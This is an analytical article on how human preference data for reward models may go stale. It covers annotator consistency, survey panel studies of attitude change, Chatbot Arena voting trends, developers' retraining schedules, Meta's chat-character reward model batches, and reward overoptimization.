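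People can be much more consistent than this. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study of how alike AI answers are, annotators rated some pairs of answers again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average on a five-point scale. It is probably easier to judge consistently whether two answers are alike than how good they are.

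Repeated labels can also differ systematically. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's function, then do it again months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places both times but labelled the segments differently. The two sets of labels followed much the same sequence of functions, but one started a step later than the other. Averaging might not remove changes like these, though one expert is too few to show how common they are.

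A long labelling project can lose consistency in ways that look like ageing. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) asked three students to label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for tweets whose labels were more than a day apart.

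Agreement between annotators fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, but this doesn't show that any of them changed their own judgment. Other things also changed over that time. The early batches took days, while the last took a month and ran into the end of the semester, and by then two of the students were giving the same label many times in a row. Three people who label a tweet within the same minute may also be sitting together. A model tested on each batch in turn would probably have seemed to get worse, even if Setswana speakers understood the tweets the same way as before.

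Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress could shift labels too. They propose that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. The paper reports no measurements, and most of the evidence it cites for strain comes from content moderation. Its main contribution is to show why such an effect would not average out. If raters give a share $f$ of the labels under strain, and strain raises the chance of preferring some answer by $\delta$, the recorded preference is

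$$\bar p=p_0+f\delta$$

where $p_0$ is the preference without strain. With illustrative values of 20% for $f$ and 15 points for $\delta$, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, however many labels the company buys.

Shared working conditions would also make labels less informative than the same number of independent labels. If raters work in clusters of $n$ people whose judgments have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by $1+(n-1)\rho$. With clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. If a company compared two such groups, a year apart, on a question where opinion is evenly split, the results would typically differ by about 10 percentage points by chance. A company that treated the raters as independent would expect a chance difference of only about 2 points, so it would see a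 5-point difference as a clear change in taste when it could easily be chance.

Only companies with records of what each rater has seen can test directly whether exposure to distressing material changes preferences. Anyone who runs a labelling project can take a simpler precaution, which is to have annotators label the same texts before and after the main job. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), a study of recognising social influence in texts, did this to look for changes that came from the work itself.

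### Years instead of days

The best evidence for longer periods comes from surveys of social attitudes. Between 2006 and 2014, the US General Social Survey interviewed several groups of adults three times each over four years. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) analysed 183 of the survey's measures, on subjects such as abortion, free speech, trust and churchgoing.

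Their test relies on the third interview. If people change their views for good, the second answer predicts the third better than the first answer does. If people only waver around a settled view, the first two answers predict the third equally well. Kiley and Vaisey therefore fitted

$$E(y_3)=\alpha+\varphi\beta\,y_2+(1-\varphi)\beta\,y_1$$

where $\beta$ shows how predictable the answers are overall. A $\varphi$ of 0.5 means there is no sign of lasting change, and values closer to 1 mean that more of the change lasts.

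If people are only wavering on a yes-or-no question, half of those whose first two answers differ will repeat their second answer at the third interview, however strongly each person leans one way. On whether abortion should be legal after rape, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first two interviews. Of these, 147 kept the new answer at the third, compared with about 129 expected from wavering alone. Kiley and Vaisey count the surplus of 18, under 1% of the sample, as lasting changes. This is too low by about half, because the 129 already includes half of the people who changed for good. The correct estimate is about 37 people, which is still only 1.6% of the sample.

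About 40% of the measures showed no sign of lasting change. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, most of the others showed lasting change in less than 1% of people, and none showed it in more than 5%. Attitudes to gay rights were an exception, at a time when leading politicians were changing their positions. On some questions, people aged 30 or under changed more than older people. Confidence in the executive branch of government had the highest $\varphi$, but a new president had taken office between interviews, so people were judging something different, which for a reward model would be a coverage shift.

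The same test would work on annotators, and three rounds of repeated comparisons would be enough. But it would miss a change in which everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, because that affects $\alpha$ and not $\varphi$. Such a change would certainly make a reward model stale. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) partly fills this gap. It treats each question in each group of respondents as a separate case, 536 in all. Settled views fitted best in 71% of the cases and lasting change in 16%, with the rest unclear. A model in which the average answer also stayed constant fitted acceptably in 83%.

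Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, objected that four years is too short. He used six longer-running surveys from five countries and found lasting change on 297 of 428 measures. But Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, point out that these changes were small, about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years on average. They think the dispute is largely about whether to ask if people change or how much they change. Across 609 measures, lasting change within individuals typically accounted for 3% to 8% of the variation in answers, stable differences between people for 55% to 70%, and temporary fluctuation and error for 22% to 37%.

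If the preferences that reward models learn changed this slowly, old data would stay useful for years. If everyone moved 0.07 standard deviations in the same direction over ten years, the share on one side of an evenly split question would rise by about 3 points. For a company collecting 100 judgments a month, the best window under the earlier formula would then be about 45 months, compared with 3.7 months when opinion moves by a point a month.

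Preferences about chatbot answers may well change faster than views on abortion or religion. Many people formed those views long before the first interview, whereas chatbots are new and keep changing, so people's views of them have had less time to settle. People's standards may also change while their rankings stay the same, as Chen and colleagues found among people voting on AI models. The surveys are therefore better evidence that a change in someone's answer is usually temporary than of how fast preferences about chatbot answers change.

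### When the public changes but individuals do not

Public opinion can change a lot even when few people change their minds. In 1972, 42% of Americans wanted public libraries to ban communist books. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* reports that the figure was 55% among people born before 1928 and 25% among those aged 26 or younger. By 2019, only a quarter of Americans supported a ban, but opinion within each of these birth cohorts had barely changed. Older people had died, and younger people with different views had replaced them.

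Sociologists call this cohort replacement. Kiley and Vaisey think it also explains most of the recent growth in support for legal marijuana, whereas many individuals changed their minds about gay marriage. The two trends would look much alike in polls that questioned different people each time.

Keskintürk, in *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change*, describes a way to separate the two processes. Divide the public into groups, where group $g$ has a share $s_g$ of the population and an average opinion $m_g$. The change in overall opinion is then

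$$\Delta M=\sum_g m_g\,\Delta s_g+\sum_g s_g\,\Delta m_g+\sum_g \Delta s_g\,\Delta m_g$$

The first sum is the effect of groups growing or shrinking, the second is the effect of opinions changing within groups, and the third covers cases where both happen together.

Suppose 70% of an assistant's long-standing users prefer detailed answers, but only 40% of newcomers do. When each group makes up half of the users, 55% of all users prefer detail. When newcomers reach 80% of users, only 46% do, so the majority has reversed although nobody has changed their mind. A company that sent the old comparisons back to its original annotators, all long-standing users, would get 70% again. If it retrained on those labels, its reward model would have the same error as before, and the labels' recent date would make the error harder to notice. It would need to recruit newcomers as annotators. If the original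 annotators had included some newcomers and the company had recorded who they were, it could instead give those newcomers' old labels more weight.

If opinions have changed within the groups instead, asking the original annotators again works well because it rules out a change in the pool. Asking new annotators would also reveal the shift, but not its cause. The surest approach is to do some of both, since either one alone can miss part of the change. In German survey data, Kratz (2025) found attitudes to immigration polarizing both with age and from one birth cohort to the next, and the difference between cohorts can hide the change with age.

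The right balance between asking the same annotators again and recruiting new ones may depend on the subject. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (2024) compared 56 survey questions in eight countries and found that opinions on more sensitive issues seem to change more through cohort replacement, in which younger generations replace older ones. If this is true of annotators, asking the same people again would miss the most change on the most sensitive subjects.

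An AI assistant's user base can change much faster than a country's population, because millions of people can take up a product within months. If Anthropic went back today to the 20 or so people who once supplied most of its comparisons, it would learn whether they had changed their minds, but not what people who began using chatbots later prefer.

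## Public votes on AI models that did not change

Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, collects votes from long-standing visitors and newcomers. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models chosen by the site, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote. Many models stayed on the site unchanged for months, so the public kept judging the same models while its expectations could change. Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 votes on pairs of such models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

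### Holding the models fixed

When users reject more answers than they did last year, either the answers have got worse or the users have become stricter. A company's own thumbs-down rate can't separate the two, because companies often update the model behind a product name. Chen and colleagues kept only dated versions that vendors publish as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0613, and models whose weights anyone can download, such as llama-2-70b-chat. They left out 23 names that could refer to a changing model. For vote $i$ on pair $p$ at time $t$, they then fitted

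$$\text{BothBad}_{ipt}=\alpha_p+\beta\cdot\text{months}_t+\varepsilon_{ipt}$$

Each pair has its own constant, $\alpha_p$, which accounts for how good its two models are. The slope $\beta$ therefore depends only on how votes on the same pair change over time. If $\beta$ isn't zero, the cause must be a change in the voters, their requests, or the platform, including how it runs the models.

The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The 1.71-point figure mostly reflects 2024, when voters cast 92% of the votes. In month-by-month estimates, the share was 17.8 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023, an average rise of about 1.2 points a month. The rise was similar, at 1.1 points a month, among the few pairs that voters judged over at least six months.

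Most pairs were on the site only briefly, so the trend comes from many overlapping pairs. However, fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%, and the later votes came only about five months after the earlier ones.

Voters who stayed on the site became stricter. Among 24,508 voters who appeared over at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month when Chen and colleagues compared each voter only with themselves. It rose by 2.30 points a month, with a wider margin of error, when they compared the same voter's verdicts on the same pair. Voters who arrived later were also stricter than those who arrived earlier. Among first recorded votes, the share rose by 1.25 points with each later month of arrival.

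The site identified voters by network address, so it could not always tell these two groups apart. Many people at a university can share one address, and one person can appear under several. Some voters whose standards seem to have changed may therefore be different people sharing an address, and some apparent newcomers may have voted before from another address. The overall rise doesn't depend on this distinction. If both results hold, a developer would notice the stricter standard either by asking the original annotators again or by recruiting new ones.

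### Stricter voters, same ranking

In Chen and colleagues' model of a vote, raising the threshold $t$ for an acceptable answer makes voters reject both answers more often. Whether it also affects the ranking depends on how perceived quality varies. Suppose the perceived quality of an answer is its reward $r$ plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, a standard assumption that leads to the Bradley-Terry model. Leaving ties aside,

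$$P(\text{both bad})=\exp\!\big(-e^{-t}(e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})\big),\qquad P(A\text{ wins}\mid\text{one wins})=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

The threshold appears only in the first formula, so if A's reward is 0.69 higher than B's, A wins two thirds of the decisive votes (those that name a winner) whatever the threshold. Raising the threshold by 0.25 increases the "both are bad" share from 15.5% to 23.3%. With other kinds of noise, raising the threshold could change the stronger model's share of decisive votes somewhat, because the comparisons that drop out may differ from those that remain.

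The votes from 2024 fit this model well. The stronger model in each pair won 66.5% of decisive votes, and this share had a trend of 0.00 points a month. The 95% interval for the share's total change over the 7.4 months runs from −1.9 to 1.9 points. Over the same period, the "both are bad" share rose by about 14 points. The share of ties stayed level, so the additional "both are bad" votes replaced decisive votes.

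The votes from 2023 fit less well. The stronger model's share of decisive votes fell during the first months, reaching a low of 9.4 percentage points below its May 2023 level. From December 2023 it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. The trend over the full period is a rise of 0.13 points a month, which doesn't reflect the early fall because so few of the votes are from those months. If the share began at about 72%, as these figures suggest, the implied reward gap between the two models nearly halved before partly recovering.

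Chen and colleagues note that the early votes were few and covered a small set of models, so the fall may be weak evidence about the public. But a fall would also be expected if voters became less attentive or the stronger models got worse. The evidence that comparisons stay stable therefore comes from about eight months of voting.

### Harder requests, altered models and a changing website

Stable rankings don't prove that voters became stricter. A harder request lowers the perceived quality of both answers, which has the same effect in the formula above as a higher threshold. Chen and colleagues therefore had to rule out harder requests in another way.

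The voting records contain no text, but LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, had used a language model to tag every request for features such as complexity and domain knowledge. After controlling for these tags, the language, and whether the request included code or mathematics, the rise was still 1.63 points a month. For easy English requests with no follow-up, it was 1.30 points a month.

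The tags are yes-or-no, so a request tagged as complex in 2024 may be harder than one tagged as complex in 2023. Chen and colleagues calculated what it would take for such unrecorded differences to explain the whole rise, assuming they biased the trend as strongly as the recorded ones. Requests would have to account for 23% of the variation in votes within pairs, while the recorded features account for about 2%. Harder requests are therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, but a direct test would have required showing voters the same requests again. Among requests that the site had flagged as frequently repeated, the rise was 1.61 points, which is within the margin of error.

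The models may also have changed slightly. A platform can run a fixed version with a new hidden instruction or a different length limit. Of 40 models with enough data, only eight passed a strict test for stable answer length. Claude 3 Opus's answers became about 3% shorter each month, and Llama 3 70B's about 6% longer. Among pairs of models that passed the test, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.16 points a month. Changes in how the site ran the models could thus account for up to a third of the main estimate, although these pairs differ from the rest in other ways.

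The site's developers changed the voting page 56 times. When Chen and colleagues measured the trend only between these changes, the rise was 1.03 points a month. On 7 August 2024, daily traffic grew from about 5,800 comparisons to 7,500, and the rejection rate for fixed pairs jumped by nearly nine points. Such a sudden jump looks more like a different group of voters arriving than a gradual change in standards. Leaving out that last week reduces the overall trend to 1.56 points a month.

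Voters might also be harsher right after seeing a very good answer. Because the site chose which models voters saw, Chen and colleagues could test this almost as in an experiment. Voters who saw a stronger model in one comparison were no more likely to reject both answers in the next. Their standards seem to depend on longer experience, perhaps with better AI in general. But the average strength of the models on the site rose at an almost constant rate over the period, so the data can't separate its effect from that of anything else that grew steadily, such as the time people spent using AI at work.

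The rise remains in all of these tests, though it is smaller in several. A cautious estimate is a little over one point a month for these voters, who chose to spend time comparing AI models. Paid annotators with written instructions may keep a steadier standard, and ordinary users may expect less.

### What this means for training labels

Thumbs-up, thumbs-down and accept-or-reject labels depend on the rater's threshold for a good answer, so they are likely to go out of date sooner than side-by-side comparisons. Across the whole site, voters rated both answers bad in 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, yet a typical model from the later month would be expected to score about 78% against one from the earlier month. A reward model trained on undated accept-or-reject labels from both months would learn that the later answers were no better than the earlier ones.

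Developers can also distort comparisons by handling rejections carelessly. Chen and colleagues count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model, though they found that leaving out all ties made little difference to their ratings. Suppose one model wins two thirds of decisive votes against another, and the share of decisive votes falls from 64% to 56% because voters reject more answers. If every other vote counts as half a win for each model, the fitted reward gap shrinks from 0.43 to 0.38. People would seem to care less about the difference between the models, even though their preferences hadn't changed.

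A developer who wants to combine old and new acceptability labels could give each period $m$ its own threshold:

$$P(\text{accept}\mid x,y,m)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-t_m\big)$$

This doesn't work if people judge each answer in only one period. Adding 1 to the rewards of all the later answers and to the later threshold would leave every prediction the same, so we can't tell from the labels whether the answers improved. Having people judge some reference answers in both periods solves this. The rewards of those answers stay the same, so any change in how often people accept them shows how far the threshold has moved. Comparing old and new answers directly would also help, because it would determine the difference in their rewards.

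Chen and colleagues tested a simpler correction on 18 frequently judged models. For each model, they estimated how the "both are bad" share changed from month to month, using only pairs that did not include that model. They then subtracted these changes from the votes on the model's own pairs. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse, and afterwards only three did.

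For example, suppose the thumbs-down rate rises from 20% to 27% for a company's assistant and from 15% to 21% for a set of saved reference answers. About six of the assistant's seven points are then common to both, and at most one suggests that the assistant has got worse. The company needs to collect the reference judgments throughout, because it can't go back later and ask people what they would have accepted.

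The correction removes any effect that the reference pairs share with the other pairs, including the effects of harder requests and changes to the website. Chen and colleagues suggest saving complete requests and answers, which would also keep the requests the same. The developer would have to leave out items that can become outdated when facts change, such as the air-fare question.

Removing the drift isn't always right. If people's needs have grown, a company deciding which answers to release should use today's standard. It still has to correct the old labels, because otherwise the reward model will give the same score to an answer that just met the 2023 standard and one that just meets today's. The same problem affects any fixed cut-off score.

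### What a stable ranking can hide

The votes show that people ranked whole models consistently. A model can keep its rank while people's reasons for preferring it change, so consistent rankings don't establish that old comparisons remain safe to train on.

Suppose people's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its length and caution. Model A's answers score two units higher than model B's on length and one unit higher on caution.

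| | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one unit of length | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Value of one unit of caution | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| A's lead over B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Effect of adding two units of length and removing one of caution | +0.5 | −0.3 |

A wins 67% of decisive votes under both sets of weights, so a study comparing whole models would find no change. But an assistant trained on the old reward would learn to give longer, less cautious answers, which people now like less. Training makes this worse because it reinforces whatever raises the score, including combinations of traits that neither original model produced.

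Other research confirms that an overall ranking gives little information about the reasons for people's votes. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) asked GPT-4o to suggest reasons for about 18,000 Chatbot Arena votes and grouped most of the reasons into 21 categories. GPT-4 ranked first overall, but in votes that seemed to depend on conciseness, it ranked third and the older GPT-3.5 ranked first. Zilinskas and colleagues found that adjusting the French votes from Compar:IA for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, although the adjusted and unadjusted ratings had a correlation of 0.93.

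Groups of voters can also change in opposite directions without affecting the total. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their figure for the stronger model's share, which pools 1,840 pairs, could hide such changes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) studied about 89,000 decisive votes from 2025 and found that around 70% cancelled out against an opposite vote on the same pair. The same percentage would cancel if everyone had the same tastes and the better model won 65% of the time, so this result does not by itself show deep disagreement among voters.

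Their evidence on language is stronger. The five models with the highest overall ratings moved by 5 to 14 places on average in rankings for single language families. Some of this movement is noise, since the researchers ranked 52 models and accepted groups with as few as 50 votes. But grouping votes by language produced much more distinct rankings than grouping them at random. An influx of speakers of one language could therefore shift the preferences reflected in the overall vote.

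The most direct evidence on the weights themselves comes from regressions that separate a model's strength from its style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) extended the Bradley-Terry model as follows:

$$P(A\text{ wins})=\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k\gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of each model, $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers on a style feature, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight voters give that feature. The weight for length was 0.249 in August 2024. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) reports 0.238 from a similar regression. A typical difference in length thus raised the longer answer's odds of winning by 28% in the first regression and 27% in the second. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, by LMArena, the company that now runs the site, also describes the style weights as fairly stable over time.

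These results support the comforting reading for length, with some reservations. The later regression also controlled for emoji and tone, and the two regressions may share some votes. In addition, LMSYS measured length as the difference between two answers' lengths divided by their total length. An answer of 500 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) therefore has an advantage of 0.11 over one of 400, but an answer of 900 has an advantage of only 0.06 over one of 800. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) reports that answers on the site were twice as long in mid-2025 as in mid-2024. If the weight on the relative difference stayed the same, each extra sentence would be worth about half as much as before. A reward model that had learned a fixed value for a given number of extra words would then be out of date, even though the regression weight hadn't changed.

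There is much less evidence about warmth and caution. In the April 2025 regression, voters favoured positive answers over neutral ones, and very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of comparisons. The August 2024 regression did not measure tone, so there is no earlier figure to compare. Caoui found that voters disliked tentative answers, but this alone doesn't show whether that dislike has changed. Researchers could check for changes by fitting the same regression separately to the votes from each period, with the same features measured in the same way. Until someone does, stable rankings are weak evidence that an old reward model still gives warmth or caution the right weight.

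### Votes since August 2024

The share of rejected answers stayed level only briefly before falling. In Caoui's data, "both are bad" made up 18.8% of votes on English requests in mid-2024 and 11.4% in mid-2025. *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026), a talk on the site's own data, reports a similar fall among the 25 strongest models. The share was about 17–20% before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and about 9% by early 2026. For expert requests about software, it fell from 23.5% to 13% in less than two years.

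This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' main result, because the models were changing. In the formula, the rejection rate depends on how far quality exceeds the threshold. If every pair of models were alike, a fall from 18.8% to 11.4% would mean that the gap between quality and the threshold had grown by about 0.26, whether standards kept rising, levelled off or fell. Gostev thinks that expectations have continued to change and that people now ask harder questions. If so, the models improved by more than the falling rejection rate suggests.

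The site and its users also changed. Between Caoui's two periods, mathematics fell from 11% to 4% of English requests, while requests for practical guidance rose from 10% to 19%. In May 2025 LMArena introduced a page where voters could continue a conversation with two newly chosen models after voting. Both new models usually received the previous winner's answer as context. Google's Gemini models did worse in these later rounds than in the first, which changed their position relative to other models for reasons unrelated to people's preferences.

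LMArena makes ratings from different months comparable by fixing the score of one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114. These ratings can't reveal a change in voters' standards, because a vote that both answers are bad doesn't show which model is better. To detect one, researchers would need to repeat Chen and colleagues' analysis on pairs of models that stayed fixed through 2025 and 2026. The 2025 data LMArena released would allow only part of this, because its identifiers cover a single session, so researchers can't tell whether the same person became stricter.

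## Deployed reward models retrained batch by batch

Companies that run AI assistants can buy new comparisons and test their old reward models on them, so they don't need public votes to learn how accurate those models remain over time. Several have described how often they do this. They retrain mainly because the assistant keeps changing, which makes it hard to tell from their results whether people's preferences have changed too.

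### Refresh schedules

Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's reward models were least reliable on the highest-scoring answers, probably because the training data contained few answers that good. To address this, they retrained weekly in 2022. They trained the best assistant they could, asked workers to compare its answers, added those comparisons to the existing ones, and trained a new reward model and assistant. They also kept several versions of the assistant in use at once, because RLHF tends to make any one version's answers less varied.

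Meta followed a similar schedule for its Llama 2 chat model in 2023, collecting more than a million comparisons from annotators in weekly batches. According to *Llama 2* (2023), a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when it has not been trained on the latest chat model's answers, so the team collected new comparisons before each round of training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six such rounds. The team trained the reward model on every comparison collected so far, but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimization (DPO). This is probably because DPO trains the assistant directly on the recorded answers, and older answers are less like what the assistant now writes.

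*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes RLHF in production as a process in which developers keep updating preference data and reward models. The intervals between updates vary widely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the coding-tool company Cursor, describes turning users' responses into rewards and releasing a new version of the coding model as often as every five hours.

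| Developer | Interval between updates | Use of older feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | About a week | Kept and pooled with the new |
| Meta, Llama 2, 2023 | Weekly batches, five successive chat models | Kept, along with public datasets |
| Meta, Llama 3, 2024 | Six rounds | Kept for the reward model, mostly dropped for DPO |
| Meta, chat characters, 2024–2025 | About four weeks, later nearly six | Kept and pooled with the new |
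| OpenAI, GPT-4o, 2024–2025 | Ten weeks on average | Not disclosed |
| Cursor, Composer | As little as five hours | Almost all feedback concerns the current version |

When these developers explain their timing, they say they want feedback on the assistant's current answers, which addresses coverage shift. None reports choosing an interval by measuring how fast people's preferences change.

### Accuracy from one batch to the next

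The most detailed record comes from Meta's chat characters, which people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues developed 15 versions of the underlying chat model between January 2024 and April 2025. The first seven preceded the public launch in July 2024, and the other eight were released to users after it.

Annotators compared replies in two settings. In static chats, they read an existing conversation and judged possible replies to its last message. In interactive chats, they talked to the character themselves and compared two replies at each turn. After each of four batches in late 2024, the team trained a new reward model on all the data collected so far. They tested every model on every batch. Each cell below gives the percentage of static comparisons that a model predicted correctly, followed by the percentage for interactive ones.

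| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| 18 October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| 18 November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| 29 December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

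The September model's accuracy on static chats fell by 15 points within 25 days. On interactive chats, it did no better than chance. Each retraining restored accuracy, but only until the next batch arrived.

Almost all of the accuracy loss came with the first unfamiliar batch. The September model was as accurate on the December batch as on the October batch. If preferences had been moving steadily in one direction, its accuracy should have kept falling. This pattern would be expected if each batch had its own mix of requests, characters and chat models.

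The October comparisons were not harder to predict either. Meta's December model predicted 73.5% of the October static comparisons, so the September model had not learned what it needed to predict them. Comparisons often do get harder as an assistant improves, though. Bai and colleagues' final reward model, trained on all phases of their data, was 74% accurate on answers from the earliest phase, 70% on the middle phase and 67% on the last. Under the Bradley-Terry model, even a perfect predictor is right only $\sigma(d)$ of the time on a pair with reward gap $d$, so a typical gap that shrinks from 1.05 to 0.71 would produce the same decline. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model was right 81% of the time when annotators called one answer significantly better, but only 55% when they saw almost no difference.

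Retraining didn't always improve accuracy on the following batch either. Adding the October data left accuracy on the November static chats unchanged at about 56%, while adding the November data raised accuracy on the December batch from 55.5% to 61.9%. A reward model scores answers from a chat model that is still in training, so its accuracy on the next batch is probably a better guide to its usefulness than its accuracy on its own batch.

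### Reversed preferences or new inputs?

Suppose that preference change alone caused the September model's loss. If a share $f$ of the judgments had reversed by October, its accuracy on the new batch would be

$$0.725\,(1-f)+0.275\,f$$

which equals 57.2% when $f$ is 34%. People would have had to reverse a third of their judgments in 25 days. In the General Social Survey, by contrast, Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change in at most 5% of people on most questions over several years.

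Such reversals should also have reduced the later models' accuracy on old data. By December, three of the four batches would have contained the new preferences. If the batches were of similar size and the reward model followed the majority, its accuracy on the September batch would have dropped to about 57%. It was actually 74.2%, slightly higher than the September model's score. The new data added to what the reward model had learned without contradicting it, so coverage shift explains the results much better than a general reversal of preferences does.

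A weakness of this argument is that a large reward model might recognise which period a conversation comes from. The chat model's style changed between versions, so the reward model could learn one preference about September-style replies and the opposite one about December-style replies. It would then stay accurate on the old batch even if human preferences had really reversed. Detecting such a reversal requires the same inputs to be judged in both periods, as Cai and colleagues' method requires, but the batches contained different conversations.

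Nie and colleagues attribute the batches' compatibility to keeping their annotation guidelines as constant as they could. This is plausible, because changed instructions can easily reverse a label, but they had no comparable batch collected under different guidelines to test it. They also changed the guidelines at least once, after version 12 of the chat model used too many emoji, so the December batch may include labels made under the new rule. That rule would have mattered for few pairs, because the team already filtered out pairs whose replies differed too much in length or number of emoji.

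Constant guidelines can also hide changes in users' preferences. Annotators who apply the same written standard in September and December may give the same labels even if users' tastes have changed. The table is therefore good evidence that the annotators' judgments stayed compatible, but weak evidence about whether the preferences of the people who talk to the characters stayed the same.

A direct test would be to give some of the September pairs to the December annotators and to users. Each pair would need several judges, because noise in single labels could hide a small change in preferences. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs, then trained a reward model on one randomly chosen label per pair. Training raised the model's accuracy from 59.0% to 60.2% on test pairs labelled in the same way, and from 66.8% to 71.0% on test pairs where all three annotators agreed,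 so noise in the single labels had hidden most of the improvement.

The best evidence that outdated inputs matter comes from an experiment on users. Nie and colleagues trained two chat models from the same starting point, one on requests sent to the latest version and the other on requests sent to earlier versions. They measured engagement breadth, which is how regularly people use the characters, and engagement depth, which is the amount of use among people who use them at all. The model trained on requests to the latest version had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than the other.

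Old requests can do harm because they include earlier turns of the conversation, written by older chat models whose style the new model imitates. In another test, the team hid all emoji from the reward model so that it couldn't reward them, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Collecting new labels for the reward model would not have removed the emoji from the conversations used in training, though a developer who saw the increase might well blame the old labels.

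### Version 12: a higher score and less use

Before releasing a version, Nie and colleagues checked how often the reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the previous version's. For version 12, released in November 2024, this win rate reached 70.7% on users' conversations, the highest of any version. But in a seven-day test with randomly assigned users, engagement depth fell by 2.9% (±2.7 points), and breadth hardly changed.

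This is overoptimization, because training had pushed the chat model towards replies that the reward model scored highly but couldn't judge reliably. Before release, the win rate on conversations from internal testing had dropped to 43.7%, which was a warning. The team then decided to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally near 60%, and to treat a wide gap between the two rates as a sign of trouble.

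| Version | Win rate, users' conversations | Win rate, internal conversations | Change in engagement depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +5.0% |

The 65% limit looks arbitrary given these results. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it, yet they brought two of the three largest gains in depth. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 respected the limit, but version 14 did not. The gap between the two win rates is a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12, the one failure, and no more than 11 for any other version. But a rule based on a single failure may not predict the next one. The gains also had other causes, such as image generation,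 which was added in versions 9 and 10. People may also use a chat character more without being better off.

An overoptimized reward is easy to mistake for an outdated one, because in both cases the scores disagree with people's judgments. Stopping training earlier, or penalising distance from the starting model more heavily, reduces overoptimization by keeping the assistant among answers that the reward model can judge. But if people's preferences have reversed, the reward model misjudges even answers like those it was trained on, and these changes only make the assistant follow the wrong preferences less closely.

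### Retraining when preferences never change

Retraining can improve a reward model a great deal even if nobody's preferences have changed. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) showed this by replacing the annotators with a fixed seven-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model. In each of four rounds, a small assistant answered 1,000 requests and the gold model picked the better answer from each pair. A much smaller reward model learned from these choices, and the assistant then trained against it.

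In the first round, the assistant scored well with the gold model until it had moved a certain distance from its starting point, after which its score collapsed and became negative. By the fourth round, assistants that had moved equally far still had positive scores, because the later reward models had been trained on the kinds of answers that assistants give after training. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained at the end.

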